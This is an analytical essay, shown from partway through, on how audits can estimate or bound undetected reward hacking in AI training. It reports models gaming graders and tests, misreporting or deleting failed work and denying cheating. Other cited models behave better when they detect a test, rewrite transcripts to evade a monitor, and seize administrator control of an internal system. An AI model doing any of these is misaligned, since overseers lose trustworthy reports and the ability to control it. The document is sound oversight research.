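| Found by each detector | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Found by at least one | 99 | 36 | 135 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 142 |

An auditor using the combined counts would conclude that about 7 shortcuts remained, when the real number is 65. Estimating each group separately gives the right total of 200. But the auditor would have to know which finds were subtle, and an estimate based on only four shared finds is very uncertain. With two shared finds instead of four, which could happen by chance, the estimate for subtle shortcuts would have doubled from 100 to 200.

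The estimate can also be too high if the detectors specialise in different shortcuts and so overlap little. False alarms have the same effect because they add to one detector's count without adding to the overlap. If 10 of the judge's 60 finds were runs without reward hacking, the corrected estimate would be 50 × 50 / 40, or about 63, so someone has to confirm every find before using the formula.

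Separating the detected shortcuts into groups doesn't help with the 40 copied patches, since neither detector has found any of them. A detector that uses different evidence could find them. If a check of network logs found 30 of the copied patches, none of them would be among the 70 shortcuts already found. The auditor would then know that the estimate of 5 misses was too low, but not how many other shortcuts all three detectors had missed.

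## How many paid shortcuts could remain after a clean audit?

A clean audit of a random sample limits how many detectable shortcuts could have earned reward in training, but not how many undetectable ones could have. Any estimate of the total therefore depends partly on an assumption about the number of undetectable shortcuts.

Suppose a model earned reward in 5 million training runs. An auditor picks 10,000 of them at random, investigates everything suspicious and finds no shortcuts. How many of the 5 million runs could still contain one?

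### What the sample rules out

Assume for now that the audit recognises every shortcut it examines. If a fraction *f* of the rewarded runs contain a shortcut, the chance that a random sample of *n* runs contains none is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when *f* is about 3/*n* (the rule of three). For a sample of 10,000 runs, 3/*n* is 0.03%, or 1,500 of the 5 million rewarded runs.

The 0.03% figure is a 95% upper limit because, at any higher rate, a sample of this size would contain at least one shortcut more than 95% of the time. It isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. Lowering the limit takes a proportionally larger sample. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, calculates that 299 clean trials put the limit below 1% and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

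A real audit misses some of the shortcuts it examines. With a sensitivity of *s*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *f* × *s*)ⁿ, and the limit becomes

3/(*s* × *n*) = 3/(0.8 × 10,000) = 0.0375%

for a sensitivity of 0.8. That allows up to 1,875 shortcuts among the 5 million runs. The sensitivity has to include the reviewers' mistakes. If an LLM judge flags 90% of shortcuts and reviewers confirm 89% of those, the sensitivity of the whole audit is 80%.

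Adding a second detector may not lower the limit. Suppose the first misses 20% of shortcuts and the second misses 30%. If their errors are independent, only 6% of shortcuts escape both, and the limit falls to about 1,600 runs. But if the second detector misses everything the first one misses, the limit stays at 1,875. *R-BED* recommends allowing for the worst case unless there is evidence of independence.

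Vets use similar calculations to show that a region is free of a disease. Absolute proof would require a perfect test of every animal, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains. One country's survey for a parasitic tapeworm needed 383 samples to rule out an infection rate of 1% with a test that detected 78% of infections. The European Food Safety Authority's *Assessment of Echinococcus multilocularis surveillance reports submitted in 2017* repeated the calculation with a detection rate of 76%, which raised the requirement to 393. The country had collected 696, but they weren't a random sample, because hunters had volunteered them and the survey had targeted the south. The rule of three also assumes a random sample, so an auditor can't apply it to runs chosen because they were easy to review.

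### When the measured sensitivity doesn't apply

The 80% sensitivity comes from testing the audit on known shortcuts, but training may have produced a different mix. Suppose the audit catches 90% of obvious shortcuts and 40% of subtle ones, and 80% of the shortcuts in the test were obvious. The table shows how the limit changes if training produced a larger share of subtle ones.

| Obvious shortcuts | Subtle shortcuts | Sensitivity to the whole mix | Upper limit for 5 million runs |
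|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% | 1,875 |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 2,308 |
| 20% | 80% | 50% | 3,000 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | 3,750 |

An auditor who doesn't know the mix of the two kinds can use the lower sensitivity, 40%, and the limit of 3,750 will hold for any mix.

Even a medical test can be much less sensitive in the field than under experimental conditions. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* describes an antibody test for a cattle disease that had a sensitivity of 83% under experimental conditions and 59% in a preliminary field study in Bulgaria. Later trials in Serbia and North Macedonia found 75–80%. In the example, lowering the sensitivity from 83% to 59% would raise the limit from about 1,800 runs to about 2,500.

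The limit also depends on how many known shortcuts the audit was tested on. If it caught 80 of 100, its true sensitivity to that mix of shortcuts could plausibly be as low as 72%, which would raise the limit to nearly 2,100.

These changes are modest because the audit still catches a sizable share of every kind of shortcut. If it caught only 1% of some kind, a clean sample would allow up to 150,000 of them, and if it caught none, the sample would set no upper limit.

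### Shortcuts the audit can't see

Call a shortcut visible if the audit has some chance of confirming it, and invisible if it falls in one of the audit's structural blind spots. Let *v* be the share of rewarded runs that contain a visible shortcut, and *u* the share that contain an invisible one. The chance of a clean audit is

(1 − *s* × *v*)ⁿ

This expression doesn't contain *u*, so the result limits *v* to 0.0375% but puts no limit on *u*. Adding the limit on *v* to an assumed limit on *u* gives a safe limit on the total, even if some runs contain both kinds of shortcut.

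| Assumption about invisible shortcuts | Most invisible shortcuts | Most shortcuts in total |
|---|---|---|
| There are none | 0 | 1,875 |
| They occur in at most 0.0375% of rewarded runs | 1,875 | 3,750 |
| They occur in at most 0.375% of rewarded runs | 18,750 | 20,625 |
| They occur in at most 1% of rewarded runs | 50,000 | 51,875 |
| No assumption | 5 million | 5 million |

A larger sample doesn't help an auditor find invisible shortcuts. Suppose the auditor examined all 5 million runs and again confirmed nothing. If the audit had a 20% chance of missing each visible shortcut, independently of the others, it would have a 4% chance of missing two. The 95% limit on visible shortcuts would therefore fall from 1,875 to 1, but the figures in the middle column of the table would not change.

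Rajan judged 6.9% of one set of test-passing patches to be wrong fixes, and an audit that only reran the tests would have passed them all. This weakens any defense of the first assumption that relies on large blind spots being unlikely. If invisible shortcuts were that common here, there would be 345,000 of them, though this figure is only an illustration because the set wasn't a random sample of training runs.

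Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a similar argument about safety tests that use a fixed set of prompts. A model could behave harmfully only on requests that users often send but the test almost never includes. A clean test therefore puts no limit on harm in real use unless we assume some link between the test prompts and users' requests. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, found no false positives in 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, but it states that this guarantees nothing about classes of component it hasn't seen.

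Methods for estimating unseen kinds of failure cover only failures that a tester would recognise, so they don't fill this gap. Li and colleagues drew simulated samples from 4,961 coding sessions whose failures were already labelled, so they knew exactly how common the unseen failures were and could check their upper limits. Nobody has such labels for invisible shortcuts.

### How much should a clean audit change anyone's mind?

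The upper limit doesn't give the probability that shortcuts are present. That also depends on what someone believed before the audit. Bayes' rule combines the two:

odds after the audit = odds before × (chance of a clean audit if shortcuts are present / chance of a clean audit if they are absent)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 0 is strong evidence against the shortcuts, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

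Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that 1% of rewarded runs contain an invisible shortcut and a 50% chance that none do. A clean audit is equally likely in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability that shortcuts are present should stay at 50%. The table compares this with visible shortcuts at several rates, each starting from the same even odds between that rate and zero.

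| Shortcuts that may be present | Number of runs | Chance of a clean audit if they are | Belief after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, 0.1% of runs | 5,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Visible, 0.0375% of runs | 1,875 | 5% | 5% |
| Visible, 0.01% of runs | 500 | 45% | 31% |
| Visible, 0.001% of runs | 50 | 92% | 48% |
| Invisible, 1% of runs | 50,000 | 100% | 50% |

A clean audit is strong evidence against common visible shortcuts but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur finds the same pattern in safety tests. A clean result on 520 prompts multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.5% rather than 1% by almost 14, but it multiplies the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% by only 1.3. Kaur therefore rejects the view that clean tests are close to worthless, and asks developers to state which harm rates their tests can address.

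The evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. If using an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. The example audit meets this threshold for visible shortcuts that occur in about 2,900 or more runs, but it can't meet it for invisible shortcuts, however often they occur.

A clean audit can affect beliefs about invisible shortcuts indirectly, if someone thinks that visible and invisible ones tend to occur together. Suppose a developer considers three possibilities:

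- a 40% chance that the model learned no shortcuts
- a 40% chance that 0.1% of runs contain visible shortcuts and 1% contain invisible ones
- a 20% chance that earlier fixes removed the visible shortcuts but left invisible ones in 1% of runs

A clean audit almost eliminates the possibility that both visible and invisible shortcuts are present, so the probability of invisible shortcuts falls from 60% to 33%. This drop depends on the assumption that invisible shortcuts usually accompany visible ones. A developer who has already spent months fixing visible shortcuts should put more weight on the possibility that only invisible ones are present, which would make the drop smaller.

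The estimated number of shortcuts also depends on starting beliefs. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different ways of expressing "no prior opinion" can give conflicting answers when no cases have been observed. In the example, two common choices give expected totals of 625 and about 310 visible shortcuts. The paper recommends stating the available information openly instead of relying on a supposedly neutral starting point. For invisible shortcuts, the estimate depends entirely on the starting beliefs. Someone who considered every rate from 0 to 1% equally likely would expect 25,000 of them both before and after the audit.

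### The cost of a wider net

An audit can raise its sensitivity by flagging runs on weaker suspicion, but it will then flag more honest runs. Suppose an audit covers 100,000 runs, 1% of which contain a visible shortcut, with a sensitivity of 98% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It produces

true alarms = 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.98 = 980

false alarms = 100,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 4,950

It misses only 20 shortcuts, but five out of six flags are false alarms. Reviewing all the flags at ten minutes each would take almost 1,000 hours.

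A smaller share of flags are real when shortcuts are rarer. If the same audit covered all 5 million runs in the main example, and 1,875 of them contained a visible shortcut, it would flag about 1,840 of those and 250,000 honest runs, so only one flag in 137 would be real. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, their list would contain more honest runs than shortcuts.

Examining more runs can lower the limit on visible shortcuts further than using a more sensitive audit, with fewer false alarms. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1% for the 80% audit and 5% for the 98% audit, so that 10,000 honest runs produce about 100 and 500 false alarms respectively. Switching to the 98% audit lowers the limit from 1,875 to about 1,530. Keeping the 80% audit and doubling the sample lowers it to about 940 with about 200 false alarms, but the auditor has to run the detector on twice as many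 runs.

Broadening an audit's search is more valuable if it makes an invisible kind of shortcut visible, since a larger sample can never do that. Reviewers must also be able to recognise the shortcut for this to work.

### Why a low rate can still mean a high risk

Even 1,875 shortcuts would be a tiny share of 5 million runs, but their effect on the model would also depend on how they were spread across environments. Suppose the runs come from 5,000 environments, each with 1,000 rewarded runs. If the shortcuts were spread evenly, most environments would contain none. If they were concentrated in two environments, 94% of the rewards there would have gone to shortcuts, and training in those environments would have done little to teach the model the intended task.

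The example audit examines an average of two runs per environment and has a 13.5% chance of skipping any particular environment, so it can't rule out a serious problem in an individual environment. To rule out a visible shortcut in 1% of an environment's runs, the auditor would have to examine about 324 runs from that environment, or about 1.6 million runs across all 5,000 environments.

Auditors may prefer to choose a few environments and examine many runs from each, because they have to understand a task before they can judge the work. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, describes the same choice for vets, who find it easier to test many animals in a few herds than a few animals in many. But animals in a herd tend to resemble each other, so each extra one adds less information. The sample is worth less by a factor called the design effect,

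1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*

where *b* is the number examined in each group and *ρ* measures how similar the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. With 25 runs from each of 400 environments and a *ρ* of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 runs are then worth about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1,875 to roughly 6,400. If every run in an environment used the shortcut or none did, the sample would be worth only 400 runs. Even an audit that never missed a visible shortcut could then rule out no fewer than 37,500 of them. Picking runs individually at random, as in the main example, avoids this loss.

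Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2, in which the developers counted four bad results among 328 prompts. They sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad, so the rate per response, which matters more to users, is unknown.

The effect of these shortcuts also depends on when they occur. If each training update uses 2,500 rewarded runs, the 5 million runs produce 2,000 updates. The 1,875 shortcuts could all fall within a single update, or one could appear in almost every update. If they were spread out this way, training would keep reinforcing the habit, and even a small advantage can make a habit common over many updates.

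Some shortcuts are also much worse than others. A model that learns to hard-code a rounding rule may write slightly worse software, while one that learns to disable a monitor could cause serious harm even if it was rewarded only a few times. A common shortcut may do little damage if it depends on a quirk of one grader and the model never uses it elsewhere. *R-BED* holds that a small expected loss never makes an irreversible harm acceptable. An auditor can examine every run in the environments where a shortcut would be most dangerous and sample the rest.

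### How financial auditors handle undetected errors

Financial auditors also draw conclusions from samples, and their standards distinguish sampling uncertainty from weaknesses in the audit itself. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1101* (2010) defines detection risk as the risk that an auditor's procedures will miss an existing misstatement that could be material, meaning important to users of the accounts.

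In an example from PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who checks 60 items and finds that the company followed its procedures each time may conclude that there is an acceptably low risk of a failure rate above 5%. This matches the rule of three, since 3/60 is 5%. The standard also describes nonsampling risk, the risk that an auditor checks every item and still misses a misstatement, either by failing to recognise it or by using the wrong procedure. For example, asking customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books won't reveal unrecorded ones. To find those, the auditor has to start from another source, such as shipping documents. Similarly, an auditor looking for reward hacking who suspects copied solutions can examine network logs instead of more finished patches.

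An appendix to *AS 2315* combines the risks in a formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × analytical risk × test risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no controls. The other terms are the chances that the company's controls, the auditor's broader analysis and the detailed tests each fail to catch it. If inherent risk is 100%, control risk 50% and analytical risk 30%, the detailed tests can miss 33% of the remaining misstatements and the overall risk will still be about 5%.

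Each check's chance of failure applies to the misstatements that earlier checks missed, so reward-hacking auditors would need to know how sensitive their audit is to shortcuts that got past the grader. Every check has a 100% chance of missing an invisible shortcut, so the final risk equals the inherent risk.

The formula also assumes that nonsampling risk is negligible. *AS 2315* says that good planning, supervision and quality control can make it so. The assumption is much less justified for reward-hacking audits, because known kinds of shortcut can get past even a careful reviewer, and nobody has a full list of the other kinds.

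Auditing standards treat deliberate concealment separately from error. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after December 15, 2026, states that auditors are more likely to miss a material misstatement caused by fraud than one caused by error. People who commit fraud may forge documents, leave transactions out of the records or lie to the auditor, and several people working together can make false evidence look convincing. PCAOB's *AS 2401* adds that methods that are effective at finding errors may not detect fraud, and that even a properly conducted audit may miss it.

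Most reward hacking isn't fraud, which requires intent. A model can find a shortcut by accident and make no effort to hide it. But training favours shortcuts that the grader misses and, if audit findings affect the reward, that the audit misses too. These can be as hard to detect as deliberate deception, so how well an audit finds a model's ordinary mistakes may be a poor guide to how well it finds rewarded shortcuts.

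The fraud standards recommend gathering evidence that is difficult to fake. *AS 2401* suggests visiting warehouses without warning, opening boxes, and checking whether a stack of goods is hollow in the middle. Under the IAASB standard, even a small fraud by senior managers is ordinarily material, partly because it casts doubt on the people responsible for the company's controls. The UK version, FRC's *ISA (UK) 240 (Revised June 2016) (Updated January 2020)* (2020), tells auditors who find a fraud to assume that it is "unlikely to be an isolated occurrence" and to reconsider other evidence. If the example audit had confirmed even one shortcut, the equivalent response would be to search the rest of that environment and any others with a similar grader.

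## Do published results support the claim that shortcuts rarely paid off?

Published results don't establish that shortcuts rarely earned reward in training. Most of them support a different claim, either that a developer's audits found few shortcuts or that the finished model seldom cheats in tests. Both could be true even if training often rewarded shortcuts.

### Three different claims

An audit may find few shortcuts because it misses most of them. The shortcuts it does find may or may not have been rewarded, because only some developers cancel the rewards for flagged runs.

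A finished model may rarely cheat in tests because the tests lack the flaws it learned to exploit, because later training discouraged cheating, or because it behaves better when it recognises a test. Conversely, a model whose training rewarded few shortcuts may still cheat on a task it can't do honestly.

"Rarely" is ambiguous too, because shortcuts can be uncommon among all runs but common among those that earn reward. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. Without an instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. About 15% of attempts passed by cheating, and these made up 37% of all passes. If passing had earned reward in training, more than a third of the rewards would have gone to cheating.

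The gap between a shortcut's share of all runs and its share of rewarded runs is larger on harder tasks, where fewer runs pass. If 1% of runs pass honestly and another 1% by a shortcut, half of the rewarded runs used the shortcut. A developer who reports hacking in 1% of runs should also report how many runs earned reward.

Kouremetis contrasts the 37% with two earlier audits of CyBench, in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs and Stein and colleagues found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Better auditing may not explain the whole difference, since the studies covered different models and NIST's figure is a share of logs rather than successful runs. But anyone relying on the earlier audits would have expected far less cheating than Kouremetis found.

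### What Anthropic has published about training

Gabor and colleagues noted that the 2025 system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks, included no validation of the detectors behind their reward-hacking figures. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, does describe a test of the company's training monitor. But Anthropic had not measured how well its checks of environments worked, so nobody can infer how many flaws those checks missed from the many they found.

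The monitor's detection rate of about 90% is the share of tested hacks that it flagged often enough to count as a severe issue, not a share of runs. If Anthropic set that threshold at 20% of the runs that used a hack, for example, a hack flagged in 25% of its runs would count as detected even though the monitor missed the other 75%. This standard suits a monitor meant to alert developers to a spreading hack, but the 90% figure can't be used to calculate how many rewarded runs contained a hack.

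In one of its misses, the monitor classified an attempt to use a tool in an unsupported way as inefficient. Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably detected hacks to make them harder to catch. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but every hack stayed above the threshold for a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the hacks below the threshold.

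Anthropic considers the repeated rewriting unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor, which is a fair reason not to treat the 40% as a forecast. The result still matters for an audit because it means the monitor's sensitivity depends on how a transcript presents a hack as well as on the hack itself.

According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the model's system card, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts with tools that repeatedly summarise them. These tools would help reviewers notice broad patterns, but their summaries could easily omit a two-line special case.

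Anthropic concluded that its monitoring gave it "strong (though not perfect) observability" into reward hacking, and that it had reduced but not eliminated hacking's direct effects on the model. This is weaker than the claim that shortcuts were rarely rewarded. Anthropic also expects that training that directly rewards a bad behaviour, such as hard-coding answers to tests, will leave signs in the environments or the training data. A shortcut that leaves the same evidence as honest work would be an exception. Anthropic acknowledges that misaligned behaviour may not always leave detectable signs, and says it can't rule out causes that its monitoring of training data would miss.

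The system card for a later model, Claude Fable 5, contains evidence about training that a transcript might not reveal. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in coding environments with a high risk of grader hacking, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% were actively exploitative. Because these environments were chosen for their risk, the figures don't give a rate for training as a whole. Awareness of being graded also isn't itself a shortcut, since a model that knows it is being graded may still do the task honestly.

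Anthropic's models later broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations, and the company wrote that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a hacking puzzle with no legitimate solution to its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low, because the incidents increased the company's uncertainty.

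A detector can also fail to run. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of a company report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological risks, which Anthropic had not noticed earlier. This classifier did not look for reward hacking, but the same thing could happen in a reward-hacking audit. A detector that is switched off raises no alarms, so its record can look the same as if it had run and found nothing.

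### What OpenAI and METR found

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a serious exploit that OpenAI missed for more than two months. OpenAI's models exploited an internal system for managing software, first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July 2026. OpenAI then revoked the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face.

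An audit statement written in June would have included none of this. Rogero argues that training reinforced the models' cooperative search for exploits, but doesn't say how many rewards the exploits earned. The case therefore proves that a developer can overlook a major exploit during training, but not that shortcuts earned a large share of the rewards. OpenAI probably missed an exploit it could have detected, since enough evidence survived for it to reconstruct what had happened.

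METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, covers finished models. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at coding tasks from an early version of MirrorCode. The model used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. METR also found, as Thaman had, that models that didn't hack standard tasks might hack harder versions. Rogero gives no sample size or miss rate for these results.

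The 80% rate suggests that training had rewarded something similar, but it isn't an estimate of how often shortcuts were rewarded, because METR chose the tasks. A low rate would be weaker evidence that training hadn't rewarded anything similar, because there are many other reasons a model might not cheat in a particular test.

### How often do finished models cheat?

The December 2026 report that the newest models cheat much less comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 private scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Two Google models released the same month, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude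 Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

These differences are too large to dismiss, and training probably explains much of them. But each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, so a low average doesn't rule out consistent cheating in particular situations. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. A model could learn to avoid such damage and still write special cases for visible tests.

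Other tests of Fable 5.2 gave different results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the model's results on an unfinished benchmark of environments that tempt a model to cheat. The model almost never cheated in most environments, but frequent cheating in two others raised its average rate to about 10%. The table compares this result with Gray Swan's and with a separate experiment in one environment.

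| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's 25 scenarios | 4.1% | Opus 5.5: 4.1% |
| Benchmark used by peralice | About 10% | Opus 5.5: about 30% |
| One tempting environment | 34% | Fable 5.1: 57% |
| The same environment, with a line calling it a benchmark of agent behaviour | 7% | Fable 5.1: 53% |

Fable 5.2 may have cheated less in the last test because it detected that someone was measuring its behaviour. The added line may also have worked as a reminder to behave, like the notice about an AI reviewer in Ghosh's experiment. In either case, a model's cheating rate can be far lower in a test it detects than elsewhere. The last test used one added line in one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

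The same post describes how an auditor can wrongly dismiss a correct flag. The benchmark's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, but peralice first took these for false alarms because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used and the difference materially changed what the solutions did. An auditor who had accepted the descriptions would have recorded a cheating rate of nearly zero. Asking the model directly may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the five models that AISI caught cheating would not admit it.

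Awareness of being tested also affects Anthropic's own audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had influenced a choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the audits make the model look better or worse than it is.

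Researchers can largely avoid this problem by studying real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes how Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studied 8,600 coding sessions. An LLM judge looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or certain than it is, and for monitor evasion, in which it weakens review of its work without permission. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that it had converted the tests.

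In the public part of the data, the judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions and severe monitor evasion in 1.9%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.1% and zero. The true rates of both behaviours could be considerably higher, because severe cases had to be flagrant or have serious consequences, and the team refined the judge mainly to avoid false alarms in such cases. The figures also don't measure reward hacking as a whole, since an agent that writes a special case for a test and describes it accurately is neither overselling nor evading a monitor.

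Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models cheat more. More capable models generally cheated more in Jain's study and in ImpossibleBench, with exceptions for some developers' models, but they cheated less in SpecBench. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on its software tasks than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test. OpenAI may have greatly reduced cheating in between, or the two tests may provoke different kinds of cheating.

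A low rate of cheating by agents working alone may also not hold for teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated when they had seen one accepted. On a new problem with no record of earlier attempts, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record.

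### Would undetected shortcuts affect behaviour?

If training rewards a habit often enough, the model should show it in use, and someone may notice even if every audit missed it. This happened when OpenAI trained a model to have a "nerdy" personality. As Rogero recounts, the reward model gave higher scores to text that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The trained models learned to mention them, and OpenAI used their outputs to train new models, which learned the same habit. People could see that something had gone wrong without finding the original rewards.

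A copied bug fix, however, is harder to notice than goblins. If a shortcut looks like honest work in the training records, it may look like honest work to users too. Users can have other evidence, such as a program that fails months later, but they could rarely trace that failure to a reward given in training.

Testing a model under different conditions can reveal a hidden shortcut. Rogero cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common. The model did much worse on unfamiliar scans. A developer could similarly test a coding agent on tasks where a suspected shortcut would fail. The developer would first have to guess the shortcut, and would have to allow for the possibility that an honest method also works less well on unfamiliar tasks.

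*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, offers a way to look for the effects of shortcuts without identifying any of them. The researchers fine-tuned versions of o3 to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, increasingly so as its original training progressed.

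This measures a general tendency to side with graders, which both detected and undetected shortcuts could have strengthened. But honest successes also earn reward and might teach a model to attend to what the grader rewards, so the trend can't be converted into a number of rewarded shortcuts. A model could also learn a narrow habit, such as returning a default value after a failed lookup, without becoming more inclined to side with graders.

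### Do subtle shortcuts do less harm?

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, found that learning to hack rewards can make a model worse in other ways. In Rogero's account, the models became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

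Anthropic also found that a method called inoculation prompting reduces the spread. During training, developers tell the model that reward hacking is allowed, so a model that hacks is following instructions instead of breaking rules. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a related experiment in which a model trained on examples of hacking did not learn to hack, because the training prompts had asked for the hacks.

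These results suggest that what a model learns from a shortcut depends on whether it treats the shortcut as wrongdoing. A model that earns reward by accident might learn only a narrow habit, and many of the early exploits in EleutherAI's study seemed accidental. Thaman found that 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If the models also treat them as legitimate, such exploits might cause less misalignment elsewhere than deliberate cheating does.

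But a shortcut that is hard for an auditor to detect can still be obvious to the model. Fable 5's hidden awareness of grading during training is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Developers are also unlikely to have permitted a shortcut they don't know about, unless their prompts allow hacking in general. If the model knows it is breaking the rules, the shortcut could have the same wider effects as an obvious hack, and it could earn reward for longer because nobody fixes the flaw.

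Rogero notes that researchers don't yet understand why inoculation prompting works, and cites *Conditional Misalignment*, a study by Dubiński and colleagues, which found that common remedies for misalignment can hide it until a particular context triggers it. Inoculation prompting can also interfere with an audit, as when the training monitor for Mythos Preview failed to flag one reward hack because the prompt had described the hack as permissible.

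Accidental shortcuts probably cause less wider misalignment, but nobody knows what share of undetected shortcuts are accidental. Researchers could test the effect of intent by training two copies of a model on the same shortcut, one with instructions that forbid it and one with instructions that don't mention it. Even if the second copy stayed honest elsewhere, it would still have learned the shortcut, and a model that skips checks can produce bad software or false research results without intending to deceive.

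### What should an audit statement say?

An audit statement is defensible if a reader can work out from it which shortcuts the audit could have found, and how many of those may remain. For the audit of 5 million rewarded runs in the previous section, it might read:

The auditor picked 10,000 runs at random from the 5 million that earned reward and found no confirmed shortcuts among them. In an earlier blind test, the same audit caught 72 of 80 obvious shortcuts and 8 of 20 subtle ones, or 80 of 100 in total. If training produced a similar mix of obvious and subtle shortcuts, then with at least 90% confidence, fewer than about 2,100 rewarded runs contained a shortcut of these kinds. The audit could not detect remembered answers or mistakes in the task descriptions, and the auditor has not estimated how often those earned reward.

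The confidence is 90% instead of 95% because both the sample of runs and the test on 100 known shortcuts could be misleading. Reporting the results for subtle shortcuts separately lets readers consider a less favourable mix of shortcuts. With only 20 examples of subtle shortcuts, the audit's sensitivity to them could plausibly be as low as 22%. If training produced only subtle shortcuts, the limit would rise to nearly 7,000 runs.

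The developer should also state whether researchers requested the known shortcuts or a model learned them by itself. The statement should cover any period when a detector was not running, whether the developer cancelled the rewards for flagged runs before updating the model, and whether the detector influenced training. Anthropic, for example, reports that it modified the classifier for its higher-risk environments to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier.

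The developer should report results from the finished model in a separate paragraph, giving the rate for each environment as well as the average. It should also run some of the tests both with and without signs that they are tests, as peralice did, and report the difference.

A developer who claims that shortcuts were rarely rewarded has to add an assumption about the kinds the audit could not detect, because a clean sample puts no limit on how often those were rewarded. In the example, the developer might assume that remembered answers earned at most 1% of the rewards, or 50,000 runs. The developer should state the reasons for choosing 1%, such as results on newly written tasks that the model could not have seen, so that unconvinced readers can substitute a higher figure.
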